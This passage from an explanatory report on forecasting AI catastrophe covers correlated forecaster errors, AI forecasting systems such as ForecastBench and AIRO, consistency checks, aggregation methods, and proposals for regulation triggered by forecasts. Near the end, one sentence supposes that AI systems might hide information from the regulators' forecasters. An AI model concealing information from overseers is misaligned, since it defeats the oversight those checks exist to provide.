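A survey of thousands of researchers can therefore measure their opinions very precisely and still be a poor guide to the risk. If half of the 20 forecasters were replaced with people from another camp, whose errors were correlated with one another but not with the first camp's, the crowd would be equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters instead of 1.9.

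Close agreement makes the problem harder to see. Suppose each of the 20 forecasters is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Their forecasts will differ from one another by a standard deviation of only about 7 points, because they share the rest of the error. Someone who assumed the forecasts were independent would calculate a standard error of 1.6 points for the average, when the true figure is 7.2.

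Nobody can measure r for extinction, because that requires knowing the true probability, but errors on resolved questions give some indication of it. In the persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on all four early questions about its abilities, which suggests that their errors are correlated even across groups. This correlation doesn't require group loyalty, because everyone lacked the same facts about the future.

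### Looking for shared sources

Written explanations can show where a correlation comes from. Two people who both say 5% might have reached it separately, or both might have read Carlsmith. To find out, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect everyone's reasons before any discussion, and remove the names, groups and forecasts.
2. Have two people separately list the sources, arguments and figures in each text, and check how often their lists match.
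3. Trace each source back to its origin. A newspaper article about the AI Impacts survey and the survey itself count as one.
4. For each pair of forecasters, divide the number of sources they share by the number of different sources they used between them.
5. Check whether pairs with more overlap also give closer forecasts, both within groups and across them.

If Jonas and Kira both rely on Carlsmith and the AI Impacts survey, but Jonas also uses a book and Kira a test of a new model, they share two of four sources, an overlap of 0.5. If people with the same sources give similar forecasts whichever group they belong to, what they read matters more than their group. If the groups' forecasts still differ when their members have read the same sources, the groups interpret those sources differently, and loyalty is one possible reason.

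Shared errors are especially good evidence that forecasters got their information from the same place. Someone who still cites a 23% chance of rapid AI progress from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel probably got it from the uncorrected report, or from someone who did. Several forecasters who repeat that mistake should count as one source on that point.

The persuasion tournament would be a good place to start, because it produced five million words of explanations. Its organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and one participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had borrowed the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and filled in their own numbers. The main obstacle used to be reading so much text, but Field had an AI model extract the objections from 42 interviews, and a model could do the same here, with people checking a sample.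 The explanations will still be incomplete, because few people list their friends' agreement among their reasons.

### The evidence for each mechanism

No published study has isolated an effect of group identity on forecasts of AI catastrophe, in either worried or sceptical groups. In the table, direct evidence means measurements of the mechanism in forecasts of AI risk, and indirect evidence means testimony or patterns that the mechanism could explain but other things could too.

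| Proposed mechanism | Evidence for AI forecasts | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried people join and unworried people don't | The Harvard audience averaged 50.5% before the talk began; nobody has forecasts from before people joined the AI safety community | Direct for one audience, indirect for the community |
| Dissenters leave | No study has followed the people who left | Absent |
| People search harder for arguments on one side | Sempere's account, and Bensinger's partial agreement | Indirect |
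| Members defer to one another | Interviews with safety experts; both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave most weight to their own peers | Indirect |
| Discussion among like-minded people makes forecasts more extreme | Forecasts hardly moved in the persuasion tournament, which had no control group | Direct but weak, and against a large effect |
| Jobs, grants and status reward agreement | Personal accounts; no forecasts from before and after people changed employer | Indirect |
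| People have an emotional stake in their forecast | Nobody has measured it | Absent |
| Members hide their doubts | No comparison of signed and anonymous forecasts, and no survey using Prelec's truth serum | Absent |
| People exaggerate to persuade others | No comparison of the same people's public and confidential forecasts | Absent |
| Labels such as "doomer" create loyalty | Experiments on other subjects only | Absent |

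## Using AI forecasters as an outside comparison

A language model has no friendships or career prospects that could influence its forecast, whereas a human forecaster may have friends at an AI safety organisation or want a promotion in a sceptical department. Models are also cheap to query. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent 3,330 requests for a study of 241 models, which cost about $35 in total. An organiser can ask a model hundreds of related questions and repeat them every day in fresh conversations, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones as they could with people, who remember their previous forecasts.

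### A record built on short-run questions

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on their forecasts of future events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models, then uses another model to turn their reasoning into a final number. The test for a difference from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with either equal skill or a modest gap.

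A program generates some of the questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May, and by July Cassi's system ranked above them on the market questions.

Good Judgment, whose business depends on superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The institute had already listed this as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Another problem is that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price. A system can therefore score well by repeating a good price. It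 would have no such price to repeat for extinction, because the biggest markets don't offer that question.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to rule out luck (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On yes/no questions, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 1.22 times the probability the bots gave it, and a 0.26-point lead means 1.003 times. The four best individual forecasters in the summer were still people. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding more bots doesn't necessarily help.

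Metaculus also runs a cup that both people and machines can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in mid-August 2026. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

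Typical Metaculus questions in 2026 were about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to list its shares, and the answers came within months. De Neufville thinks AI forecasters' main advantage is speed. In half an hour a model can do research that would take a person a week, so it can ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates and detailed analysis. One agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate, and faster research won't provide one.

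### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the institute began to publish machine forecasts of catastrophe itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which works as follows:

1. The institute picks the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.
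2. Each model does its own web research and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The process runs weekly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).
3. The models forecast whether an event will kill at least 10% of the world's population, for deadlines from six months away to 2100. They do this for events with any cause and for events with AI as the proximate cause.
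4. The institute takes the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two forecasts.
5. The models also forecast the top ECI score six months ahead, then say how the risks would change if the real score turned out higher or lower.

The dashboard also covers smaller harms, but their thresholds include illness and financial damage as well as deaths (for example, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage).

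The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September with the answers that LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Deadline | AI-caused catastrophe, AIRO | AI-caused catastrophe, LEAP experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, LEAP experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
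| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The machine forecast for 2050 is three times the experts' forecast, but it is much closer to the 5% that the same experts gave when they assumed rapid AI progress. Perhaps the machine forecast largely assumes rapid progress. Asking the models for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress would show whether the difference comes from expectations about the speed of AI progress or about AI's dangers.

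For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and one gave a far lower number. The median alone doesn't show this split, and replacing one model could change the median noticeably.

The models' median forecast for the top ECI score in March 2027 was 176. When the forecasts assumed a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own range, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. Human and machine forecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress, so a reader who expects this to continue could use the factor as a rough correction.

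There are two reasons to be careful with AI models' conditional forecasts. First, Alexander reports that when the institute tested models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they hadn't entirely understood the idea. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters. Second, a conditional forecast doesn't isolate a cause. If AI improves unusually fast because companies are racing and skipping safety tests, some of the extra risk comes from the skipped tests. To study the difference between conditional and causal forecasts, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

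The ForecastBench result is also only indirect evidence of AIRO's reliability, because the systems the institute named as having reached parity came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, whereas AIRO uses general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

### Are 241 models 241 opinions?

Kauk gave the models the exact wording of the main 2023 AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models had no web access. Their answers varied far less than those of the researchers who had answered the same question.

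| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

If the models were independent forecasters, the margin of error on their average would be about 0.6 percentage points. Nobody knows the risk of extinction that precisely. The models probably agree because they learned from largely the same text, including the published surveys. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training.

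Such an average would also give more weight to people who write more. If Sempere is right that the worried side has searched much harder for arguments, the models were trained on the results of that search, though also on much journalism that treats the subject as science fiction.

AIRO's models can pick up human opinions again when they search the web. Unless the institute blocks the relevant pages, they can read LEAP's forecasts and AIRO's own forecasts from the week before. They can also pick up mistakes. For example, the institute's launch post says Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of human extinction, but Axios reported that his 25% was for things going "really, really badly". A model that repeats the extinction version in its rationale probably got it from that post or from another source that made the same mistake.

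It is unclear whether companies' interests affect their models' forecasts. In Kauk's study, models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, after adjusting for price, age and other features. The difference is equivalent to a Chinese model giving about 12% where an American model would give 10%. It could come from the training text, later adjustments or something else the developers do differently. A company's public position doesn't simply pass into its models. Anthropic's leaders are among the more worried people in the industry, but its Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast in AIRO, and its Fable 5.1 gave a figure at least three times as high.

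More expensive models also gave higher risk estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens (units of text) to 13.2% at $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their estimates may be more accurate, but they may also have been trained differently. AIRO selects its models for capability, and that choice alone might raise its forecasts.

Newer models agreed more closely with one another, though their estimates were no higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released since. Kauk considers whether models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but shared training data would produce the same convergence. Training a model on data that contains no published estimates and then asking it the question would help decide between these explanations, though only a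 developer could afford to.

### Checks that need no outcome

Anyone with access to a model can test whether its forecasts at least fit together. The first precaution is to ask more than once. In Kauk's study, single answers had a reliability of 0.54, meaning that nearly half the variation came from differences between repeated runs of the same model at the same setting. If one answer has reliability R, the average of k answers has reliability

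kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

which is 0.85 for five answers. Each question should go into a new conversation, because a model that sees related questions together can adjust its answers to match.

Next, ask for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this method to questions nobody can verify soon, such as whether doctors will revive a cryopreserved person before 2200. The error is

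ε = |f(yes) + f(no) − 1|

where f is the model's forecast. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports this error for two models on 480 pairs of questions. It averaged 6.4 percentage points for a model called Jev. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 12.2 points when the model wrote out a probability, and 29.3 points when the researchers read the probability from the first token of its answer. The two methods even erred in opposite directions, with Qwen's pairs adding up to about 105% on average in the first case and 74% in the second.

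Suppose a model gives an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 a 6% chance and, in another conversation, gives "no such catastrophe" an 88% chance. The two answers add up to 94% instead of 100%, an error of only six points, but the second implies a risk of 12%, twice the first. An error of that size matters little for an election but a great deal for a catastrophe, so for rare events it is better to compare the two implied risks as a ratio.

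An event also can't be less likely than something that implies it, a condition included in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). For example, an AI-caused catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, and a catastrophe by 2030 can't be more likely than one by 2050. AIRO's published medians satisfy both conditions. This test is easy to pass, because the medians can be in order even when an individual model's answers are not, and a forecaster who called every catastrophe impossible would also pass.

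A forecaster's conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is, must average to its overall forecast, as Hugo's did. If a model gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.47% chance, and 0.60% if AI scores above the model's median forecast, it must give 0.34% if AI scores below the median, because the two cases are equally likely. A model that raises its forecast in both cases has probably misinterpreted the question.

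Rewording the question can show whether a model is estimating the risk or repeating a published answer. Kauk used a single English prompt, and the question may have been in the training data along with its published answers. One could replace the familiar phrase about "disempowerment" with a death toll, ask for the answer as "1 in X", translate the question, or change the deadline. A model that gives roughly 10% for 2030, 2050 and 2100 alike is repeating a number from its training data.

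The most useful test for group identity uses prompts from opposite camps. A worried researcher and a sceptic each write a page of arguments, and the model makes forecasts after reading one page, the other, both in each order, or neither. If it gives 6% with no page, 15% with the worried researcher's page and 2% with the sceptic's, the first page has multiplied the odds by 2.8 and the second has divided them by 3.1. The choice of page would then change the forecast by more than the gap between AIRO and the experts.

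A researcher can then leave out the arguments and tell the model only that the person asking works at an AI safety organisation or in a sceptical computer science department. That affiliation provides almost no evidence about the risk. If the forecast changes with it, the model is adjusting its answer to its audience, and a forecast requested by someone from either camp is no longer an outside opinion.

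## Combining the forecasts and deciding how far to rely on them

Someone who has run all these checks will usually still have several forecasts that disagree. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 25%, and a minister wants one number. There are three common ways to get it:

- The mean is 7.6%.
- The median is 2%.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). The fifth root of the product of the five odds is 0.0238, which is a probability of 2.3%.

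The minister could honestly announce 2% or nearly four times as much. The difference can be larger in real data. Seven of the 163 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, the mean yearly risk was about 22 times the geometric mean.

### What each average assumes

Changing the five forecasts slightly shows how the averages behave.

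| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.6% | 2% | 2.3% |
| The lowest forecaster says 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 7.6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| The highest forecaster says 90% instead of 25% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Two more people join and say 10% | 8.3% | 10% | 3.6% |

The mean hardly depends on how low the low forecasts are. The geometric mean does, so one careless low answer can drag it down, and a single zero makes it zero. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it can jump when a couple of people join one side.

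The mean of the probabilities is the right choice if one forecaster has a good estimate, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which forecaster is the good one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case, and adds that the expected harms and benefits of a decision depend on the probability itself, not on its logarithm. A commenter replied with a lottery example. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The mean therefore works only if the outlier has a real chance of being right.

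The geometric mean does better when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person checks the first bed, another checks the second, and neither sees it. Each then divides nearly all their probability between the two beds they didn't check. The arithmetic mean gives the third bed just under 50%, while the geometric mean, with the three probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%, gives it about 95%. The geometric method also responds consistently to news, so if everyone agrees that a discovery doubles the odds of catastrophe, the combined odds double too. Neyman cites evidence that it usually beats the arithmetic mean on questions with known answers.

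In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. The mean of the two is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The two sides had read much the same arguments and disagreed about how the world works, so it is more plausible that one side is roughly right than that each holds half the evidence. That favours using the mean to combine the two camps' forecasts. The mean also makes the underlying assumption easy to see, because someone should believe 10% if they give each camp an even chance of being right. If they give the concerned camp one chance in five, they should believe 4.1%. Within a camp, where people start from similar assumptions, the median or the geometric mean is a better summary.

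### When to push the result towards an extreme

The best combined forecast is sometimes more extreme than every individual forecast. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. Someone who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. If two people both say two thirds, the combined forecast should stay at two thirds if they saw the same flip, but rise to three quarters if they saw different flips, because together they have seen two heads.

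Forecasters call this adjustment extremizing. With log-odds meaning ln(p/(1 − p)), the formula is

log-odds of result = log-odds of start + k × (average log-odds − log-odds of start)

Here the start is the probability everyone held before seeing any evidence, and k is the strength of the push. If k is 1, the result is the ordinary geometric mean of odds. If n forecasters have completely independent evidence, k should be n. According to Neyman, k = 2 has worked well on real data.

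Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved that an average of differing forecasts is too close to the base rate even if every forecaster is well calibrated. The average should therefore be moved further from the base rate. They also corrected the common mistake of moving it towards the nearer of 0 and 100% instead. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the adjusted forecast should be above 30%.

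For AI catastrophe nobody agrees on a base rate, and this makes the method nearly useless. With k at 2, the five forecasts give these results:

| Assumed starting probability | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 36% |

The same five forecasts can thus justify either nearly dismissing the risk or being alarmed by it. The case for extremizing at all is also weak here, because forecasters of AI risk have mostly read the same arguments and surveys. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) finds that plain averages can work well when forecasters share most of their information. Extremizing would be reasonable if the panel members had each studied different evidence and had agreed on a starting probability beforehand.

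### Weighting by group instead of by head

All the averages so far give each person equal weight, so a camp can raise or lower the result by bringing more people. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of forecasters who share errors is only as informative as a smaller group of independent ones. For experts who form polarised clusters, Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) found in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* that the best method is to average within each cluster and then take a weighted average of the results. If individuals in every cluster are equally accurate, a cluster of n people whose errors have a correlation of r gets a weight proportional to n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the number of independent forecasters it is equivalent to.

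If we call the three lowest of the five forecasters sceptics and the other two worried, the sceptics' mean is about 1% and the worried forecasters' mean is 17.5%. Now suppose one group grows tenfold and its new members give the same mix of answers as the old ones.

| Method | 3 sceptics, 2 worried | 3 sceptics, 20 worried | 30 sceptics, 2 worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of everyone | 2% | 10% | 1% |
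| Mean of everyone | 7.6% | 15.4% | 2.1% |
| Mean weighted by camp, r = 0.5 | 8.8% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Mean with equal weight for each camp | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

If every forecaster gets equal weight, changing only who is recruited moves the mean from 2.1% to 15.4%, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. The weights for r = 0.5 narrow that range to 7.8%–10.2%.

A weakness of weighting by group is that the result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If the analyst splits the worried camp into company staff and academics, both with the same average forecast, and gives all three groups equal weight, the combined forecast rises from 9.3% to 12%. Splitting the sceptics instead lowers it to 6.5%. The analyst should therefore define the groups by employer, training or reading before seeing any forecasts. The formula also assumes that the camps' errors are independent, which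 is probably not entirely true, as the tournament's early results suggested.

### Why a fixed discount is arbitrary

A reader who suspects the worried camp of exaggerating, and wants to correct for it, has to adjust the odds rather than subtract percentage points, because subtracting five points would turn a 2% forecast into −3%. The size of the correction would still be a guess, since nobody has measured a group identity effect on forecasts of AI catastrophe. Halving the odds, for example, would have even less evidence behind it than the original forecast.

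One can still ask how much an unknown bias might matter, as long as one tries it in both directions and on both camps. Suppose each camp's odds could be wrong by a factor of two:

| Assumption | Sceptics | Worried | Equal-weight mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | 1.0% | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Both camps' odds are twice what they should be | 0.5% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| Only the worried camp's odds are too high | 1.0% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
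| Only the sceptics' odds are too low | 2.0% | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Both camps' odds are half what they should be | 2.0% | 29.8% | 15.9% |

The result is best reported as a range from 5% to 16%. Someone who tried only the second or third row would have reported about 5% as the corrected forecast.

A correction based on a measured bias can become outdated. Questions on the forecasting site Metaculus once resolved "no" more often than its users expected, and an average that pulled forecasts towards zero improved accuracy. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* reports that the advantage had disappeared when the test was repeated later.

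### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no averaging method can make these forecasts reliable enough to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a probability doesn't count as one. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to provide evidence for such a forecast.

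One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none for extinction from AI. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but we can't learn from them whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another option is to calculate the risk from a tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they can infer from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size, and use physics to calculate the damage. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

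That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer. They think a good record on other questions doesn't help either, because exaggerating the chance of very rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that reliably showing the first is better would take about 100 million questions using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

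Those numbers are so large only because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about AI in practice, because nobody has 1,000 independent possible disasters to ask about.

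They also list reasons to expect forecasts to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. In a footnote, they set aside reasons for forecasts to be too low, on the grounds that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That rule is defensible for deciding when a government may restrict people, but it is a poor way to estimate a risk, because the forecasts could still be too low.

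### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

One reply is that refusing to use a probability doesn't avoid relying on one. If a measure costs C and removes a share f of the risk of a loss L, it is worth its cost when the probability is higher than

C / (f × L)

Suppose a catastrophe kills 800 million people and a government values each life at $1 million, so L is $800 trillion. A safety rule that costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.025%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving such a figure. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%.

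The reply is incomplete, because f is as uncertain as the probability. A government might reject the rule because it doubts the rule would work. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which would make f negative and the restriction wrong at any probability. But a reader of their essay pointed out that uncertainty also applies to their own view. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies raise it.

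A range of forecasts can also be enough to make a decision. All five forecasts, from 0.1% to 25%, are above the safety rule's break-even point of 0.025%, so the five people could support the rule without settling their differences. A pause in AI development that costs $8 trillion and halves the risk breaks even at 2%. Two of the five would want the pause, two would oppose it and one would be indifferent. People can find out whether their disagreement matters to a decision by working out the break-even point first.

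Some measures, such as protecting power grids against cyberattacks, may be worthwhile even if AI never threatens humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such policies, so the two sides agree on them. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* goes further, arguing for urgent research and precautions even if there is only a 1% chance that within a decade we will have technology that humanity might not survive. It doesn't specify what the precautions should be.

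The two sides still disagree about costly restrictions whose break-even point lies within the five forecasters' range. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these restrictions until someone can justify a high estimate to people who doubt it. Their critics reply that waiting is also a gamble and that it puts other people's lives at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the arithmetic, because with $800 trillion at stake, even a made-up probability can justify almost anything. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. This is a serious objection to using the formula alone, though it applies less to the forecasters' range than to probabilities like one in a billion.

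Forecasts can also leave out what a decision depends on. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government with an accurate p(doom) would still not know which danger to prepare for.

Narayanan supports some kinds of AI forecasting. He co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which collects forecasts that people can check, and he and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects in their essay.

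### Rules that a forecast would trigger

Many existing proposals would tie safety rules to what an AI system can demonstrably do. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that regulators act earlier, based on forecasts. A government or outside agency would run a set of AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the company carries on as planned. Development would pause if the estimate crossed a threshold, and resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

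Abaluck writes out one question in full. If OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 for general use before 1 June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse, what is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause? This question would pass most of the tests for being well specified.

He doesn't set the threshold, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. Before anyone relies on the system, he wants evidence that AI forecasters with inside information beat superforecasters and markets at predicting things that happen more often, such as release dates, benchmark scores of unreleased models and security failures short of disaster.

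Those tests are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the pause begins when the forecast risk reaches 1%. If the forecasts are ten times too high, the industry will stop at a true risk of 0.1%, and if they are ten times too low, the true risk will reach about 10% before the pause begins. To check that events forecast at 1% happen between 0.5% and 1.5% of the time, a regulator would need about 1,600 independent forecasts with known outcomes. Good calibration on release dates can't replace those forecasts, because the probabilities involved are rarely that small.

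Random variation would also cause false alarms. Suppose the right forecast is a steady 0.5%, but each weekly estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The estimate will then exceed 1% about one week in twelve, and almost certainly at least once a year. Requiring it to exceed 1% three weeks in a row would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 3%, if the errors are independent from week to week.

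The regulator must also choose in advance which kind of average to use. If five AI forecasters gave the five probabilities from the start of this section, the mean would reach a 5% threshold, but the median and the geometric mean would not. The regulator might never be able to score the most alarming forecasts, because a pause would prevent the release they are conditional on.

Abaluck acknowledges that companies or AI systems might hide information from the forecasters. He also says that a conditional forecast can show that some action is necessary without showing which one. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object most to the secrecy. To protect company secrets, the system would publish only probabilities and share the explanations only with regulators.

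### A model report of a forecast

The example below uses the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, as summarized by the Forecasting Research Institute. It fits on half a page, and a journalist could shorten it without losing the deadline or the definition.

| Item | Report |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome | AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Deadline | 2050 |
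| Forecast | 2% (median) |
| Range | 1% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 5% if it is rapid; both are medians, and individual answers vary more |
| When people answered | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
| Who answered | Experts from industry, academia and policy |
| How they were recruited | The institute chose them; they are not a random sample of AI researchers |
| Weighting | One vote per person, with no correction for group bias |
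| What has been scored | Nothing about catastrophe; in a 2022 tournament, other experts underestimated how fast AI would improve |
| What would change it | Faster AI progress, which respondents said would leave less time to adapt; smaller disasters, which some expected to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could happen |
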